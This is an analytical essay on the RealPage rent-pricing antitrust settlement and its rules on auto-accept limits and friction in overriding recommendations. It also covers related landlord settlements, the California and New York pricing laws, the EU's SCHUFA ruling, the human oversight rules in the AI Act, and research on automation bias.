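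However, the judgment doesn't cap the figure. It lets either the "licensee or user" set it, so a landlord's head office could choose 10 percent for every building and leave the property managers no say. A RealPage adviser could still suggest 3 and 8 percent, and a customer with no preference might well accept.

Auto-accept limits can differ for rent increases and decreases. A landlord could automatically accept increases of up to 5 percent but require review of every cut. Rents could then rise without any action by a busy manager, who would have to find time to approve cuts.

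The judgment requires symmetry in what it calls the governor, a limit on how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's. The customer chooses the percentage. At 4 percent, a $2,000 recommendation can change to anything between $1,920 and $2,080 the next day. The Department of Justice summarizes this as a rule that any limit on price increases and decreases must be symmetrical, but the clause applies only to the governor.

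The clause is also an awkward fit for the governor the government described. That governor allegedly replaced the day's best rent with a recent average if the best rent would bring in less revenue than the day before. This works as a lower limit with no matching upper one, so RealPage would have trouble defending it under the new terms. But the judgment defines a governor as a percentage limit, and this rule doesn't set one.

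Another clause deals with the alleged hard floor and soft ceiling. Customers must be able to let recommendations fall below the lowest comparable rent to the same extent that they can exceed the highest. If comparable flats rent for $1,900 to $2,300 and the software can recommend 5 percent above the top ($2,415), the customer must be able to let it go 5 percent below the bottom ($1,805). The Department of Justice adds that the landlord must choose the percentage. The clause doesn't specify what happens before a customer chooses, and research on defaults suggests that many customers would keep the initial setting.

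RealPage's software also must not reduce a building's target number of leases, except to round it to a whole number. This would end the alleged revenue protection rule. Once a floor plan has reached its target, the software must base the recommended rent on the building's own information instead of competitors' rents.

These rules could reduce override friction even though they don't mention overrides. When the model calculates a lower rent and the manager agrees with it, the manager could accept the cut with a click instead of having to reject a recommendation that a guardrail had kept high.

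### How much friction remains

The judgment forbids RealPage to offer a product that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a customer's ability to reject a recommendation. An exception lets owners and management companies keep records in the software about their decisions to reject recommendations.

It is unclear whether this exception allows a mandatory justification for refusing. It plainly allows an optional notes field. If RealPage made every customer fill in a box before refusing, that would seem to impede refusals. If RealPage only supplied the box and a landlord made it compulsory for its own staff, the landlord would be keeping records, as the exception allows, but RealPage would still be offering a product that slows down employees who want to refuse.

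Even a complete ban on the box might not change much. In the earlier invented example, removing only the box would lower the manager's acceptance rate from 62.5 to 58 percent, while removing only the prospect of escalation would lower it to 44.5 percent. The judgment restricts RealPage but doesn't govern how a landlord manages its employees, so a regional manager can still read the records and question anyone who refuses too often.

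RealPage may not require customers to accept recommendations or reward them for doing so, and it may not reward its own staff for getting customers to accept. For example, RealPage could not pay a bonus to advisers whose customers accept 90 percent of recommendations, but a landlord could still pay its property managers a bonus for accepting that share.

RealPage's advisers can also keep discussing rents and settings with individual customers, as long as they rely on public data or the customer's own. An adviser who delayed a rent change until a regional manager approved it would probably be impeding an override, since the judgment covers services as well as software. It is less clear whether an adviser who phoned to ask for a reason would be doing so, though the call might discourage a junior manager from refusing again.

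Some of these terms may be easier to enforce than others. The government can inspect RealPage's code and interview its staff, and a monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. These powers should be enough to show whether auto-accept comes with preset limits. But the Department of Justice explains that a court can hold RealPage in contempt only for breaking terms stated "specifically and in reasonable detail". The ban on impeding refusals is broad because it is worded so generally, but that wording might also make a judge hesitate to apply it to an extra click or an unwelcome phone call.

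### Objections and the court's decision

Making refusals easier may do little to lower rents if recommendations still influence the managers who refuse them. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, made this objection in February. In its example, RealPage recommends a 20 percent rent increase to every customer in a market. Each landlord expects its competitors to have received similar advice, so each feels safe raising rents by 10 percent. Rents rise across the market, though no landlord has accepted the recommendation and RealPage hasn't used any confidential data. The Institute argues that the settlement doesn't account for the gap between recommended and final rents.

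The mechanism is plausible, but the example works only if landlords keep paying for arbitrary advice. A landlord who raised rents by 10 percent might soon have empty flats, particularly if some competitors didn't use the software. Also, advice is useful only if it sometimes changes a price, so probably no settlement could remove this kind of influence without banning recommendations altogether.

The Institute's objection to the data rules could matter more, given the weight that US courts have put on pooled data. The judgment restricts the use of data from properties that have a different owner from the "Subject Property", a property that the software prices. If the term refers only to the building being priced at that moment, RealPage can't use competitors' confidential data to price it. If it refers to every building that uses the software, the restriction covers only data from non-customers,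 and RealPage could go on pooling its customers' data. The Institute considers the narrower meaning more consistent with the rest of the judgment, but it asked the government to clarify the wording because RealPage would benefit from the broader one.

In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published in May, the Justice Department replied to eight comments and stood by the settlement. According to the department, the court only has to confirm that a settlement is "within the reaches of the public interest", not decide whether the objectors have proposed better terms. The court could therefore approve the settlement even if the Institute is right about the gaps.

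A settlement that the government filed with the landlord Willow Bridge on July 6, 2026 refers to entry of the RealPage judgment as a future event, so the court had apparently not entered the judgment by then. It is unclear whether the court has done so since.

RealPage has to follow the terms in the meantime because it signed a separate agreement to comply until the court decides. The ban on rewards applied as soon as the court approved that agreement, and RealPage had 180 days to change its software. If the court approved the agreement promptly, the deadline fell in late May 2026. The judgment's seven-year term starts only when the court enters it, and the government can end the term after four years.

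### Settlements with landlords and renters

The settlements with individual landlords restrict which pricing software the landlords can use but do less to address override friction. Greystar's settlement, which the Justice Department filed in August 2025, bars the company from using software that relies on competitors' sensitive data.

Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 flats, agreed to further limits in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026). It may not use another company's software that requires or pays it to accept recommendations. It also may not use software with a price floor or a limit on rent cuts, unless it or the building's owner chose the limit without basing it on competitors' confidential data. Software that only makes refusing slow would meet these terms. Willow Bridge may instead use any product that complies with the RealPage judgment, which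 restricts such friction.

LivCor accepted the same limits on requiring or rewarding acceptance in a June 2026 settlement with nine states (Colorado Attorney General, *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2026). It agreed to pay $7 million and denied wrongdoing. Pinnacle settled with the federal government in September. According to the Department of Justice, Pinnacle may not use software that bases price floors on competitors' rents, and any supplier other than RealPage must certify that its product meets the settlement's terms.

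Willow Bridge also has its own pricing software, RaMi. The settlement limits the data RaMi can use, but the rule against required acceptance applies to RaMi only if Willow Bridge licenses it to other companies. Willow Bridge could therefore order its own property managers to accept every RaMi recommendation. This would raise little concern under competition law, because a company may set its own prices and tell its employees to charge them. But the order would bind property managers at least as much as anything RealPage allegedly did.

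Renters in the Tennessee lawsuit reached separate settlements that create a fund of $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The fund covers people who paid rent between October 18, 2018 and November 21, 2025 at buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right.

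A federal judge gave the settlements final approval in October 2026. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* reports that dozens of corporate landlords were among the accused. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, quotes a legal expert who cautioned that the approval is "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

Some government claims have continued despite the federal settlement. RealPage argued that the settlement made the states' claims moot, and the states asked the North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In its own case, the District of Columbia agreed to settle with two more landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. If any of these claims reaches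 trial, a court could test the allegations about auto-accept and refusals for the first time.

### California and New York

Two states have passed laws that don't depend on the outcome of the RealPage cases. California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people or companies use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an unlawful agreement, or while coercing another person to adopt the price the algorithm recommends.

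The coercion rule doesn't require an agreement among competitors, so California plaintiffs may have a claim when a supplier makes its recommendations hard to refuse but its customers have no agreement with each other. The US rulings on Cendyn and RealPage left that situation open.

The law doesn't define coercion, so it is uncertain how much friction amounts to it. An obvious candidate would be a supplier cancelling the contracts of customers who refused too often. A comment box that takes two minutes to fill in probably wouldn't count, at least by itself. Escalation falls somewhere between these, and a court might consider what happened to employees who persisted.

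AB 325 covers public as well as confidential competitor data, so RealPage could comply with the federal data rules, switch to competitors' advertised rents, and still be subject to the California rule on coercion. The law also makes it easier to sue under the state's main competition statute, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes and is stricter about the software. It covers software that collects information such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents or other terms. A company may not knowingly or recklessly help landlords avoid competing by supplying such software, and a landlord who uses its recommendations to set rents can also be liable.

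Override friction hardly matters under this law, because a supplier can't defend itself by pointing out that customers can refuse a recommendation with one click. A landlord that rejected every recommendation could argue that it didn't use them to set its rents, but continuing to pay for the software could weaken that argument. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech.

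### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender turned a woman down because of her score, and she asked SCHUFA for information about it. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

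The EU court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The EU court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision, because the applicant would then have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank might not know.

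Under this test, whether a lender follows a score matters more than why. In the Cendyn cases, by contrast, judges considered whether hotels accepted 90 percent of recommendations out of trust, convenience or an agreement. A lender that follows a score because it is accurate draws on it just as strongly as one whose staff are afraid to depart from it. The court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a lender that overrides a fifth of low scores couldn't be sure whether its reliance counts as strong.

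The ruling doesn't prohibit such scores outright. The law allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent, subject to safeguards. Because the law protects individuals, it wouldn't normally apply to the advertised rent of a vacant flat. It would be more likely to apply to a score used to screen applicants for the flat.

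### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output and to disregard, override or reverse it. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

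The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but not setting rents. The requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The requirement that overseers have authority means more than giving them an override button, because a clerk who fears her supervisor arguably lacks authority. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. A company could provide a training video, a warning and a clearly labelled override button, and its staff could still accept everything. Regulators could respond by interpreting the word "effectively" to require evidence, such as the results of tests with planted errors.

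The Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but only when the system is used to identify people from biometric data at a distance. Skitka's pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, which is a reason to doubt that a second person helps. But the pairs worked together at the same screen, so the result doesn't show how well two separate checks would work.

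### Can a right to override do harm?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. The 41 policies he examined rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they do badly. The promise of oversight then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system causes harm, its makers and the agency that bought it can blame the employee who failed to step in.

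Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, but he doesn't conclude that they should remove the employee. He also wants the public to have a chance to review and reject the plan. An agency that couldn't show that its staff catch errors would have to find another safeguard or do without the software.

The best counterexample in the evidence so far comes from Allegheny County, where hotline workers often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) offers a broader reply. Besides correcting errors, it argues, people in these systems can explain a decision to the person it affects, treat that person with respect, take responsibility, or slow the process down. A clerk who rarely spots a mistake may therefore still be worth having.

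Error correction isn't the only purpose of oversight, as this reply says, but Green's concern remains. If an agency tells the public that staff will catch mistakes, it needs evidence that they do. The Allegheny case doesn't show that oversight works in general, because its workers had experience and records that other overseers may lack. Polish clerks also had the right to override but almost never used it. Since a formal right to override doesn't guarantee that staff will use it, Green's demand for evidence about each system seems reasonable.

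His argument also applies to the RealPage settlement. If rents stay high after it becomes easier to refuse a recommendation, RealPage and its customers can claim more credibly that landlords chose those rents freely. That claim would be fair if managers had decided for themselves, but misleading if they still feared their supervisors or took the recommendation as their starting point.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

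Judging whether overrides help requires different evidence under competition law and the AI Act. The RealPage settlement is meant to make landlords decide independently, so more overrides could count as success even if some of them lose the landlord money. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to prevent harmful errors, so more overrides help only if the recommendations people reject are wrong.

| Measure | Where it appears | Experimental evidence |
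|---|---|---|
| Less work to refuse | RealPage judgment | People reject more, but not always more accurately |
| Awareness of automation bias | AI Act | Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors |
| Reasons for accepting as well as refusing | None of these rules | Students accepted fewer flawed suggestions |
| A decision before seeing the advice | None of these rules | Often reduces reliance on wrong advice, with drawbacks |
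| Auto-accept limits that the customer must set | RealPage judgment | Untested |
| Equal limits on rises and cuts | RealPage judgment | Untested |
| No rewards for acceptance | RealPage, Willow Bridge and LivCor settlements | Untested |

The evidence for making refusals easier is indirect, since neither of the relevant experiments involved rents or a software supplier. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* rejected more figures when they didn't have to supply a correction, and clinicians prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics after researchers removed the box prompting them for a reason. There is better evidence that requiring reasons for acceptances as well as refusals improves judgment, but it comes from one class of students, and nobody has tested the requirement on people who make the same decision every morning.

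Untested requirements can still be useful. Equal limits on rises and cuts would remove a bias by arithmetic, whatever managers do. Making customers choose their own auto-accept limits would have a less predictable effect, because they might choose carefully, copy the old defaults or turn the feature off.

RealPage's deadline for changing its software may make it possible to test whether requiring landlords to choose their own auto-accept limits leads managers to review more rents. Some landlords had presumably been using the default limits, while others had already chosen their own. Both groups lost access to competitors' confidential data at about the same time, but only the first group lost its defaults. If the share of rents that managers reviewed rose more in that group, the requirement to choose would be the likely reason, although landlords who had never touched their settings might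 also respond differently to the other changes. The monitor could request the records needed for this comparison.
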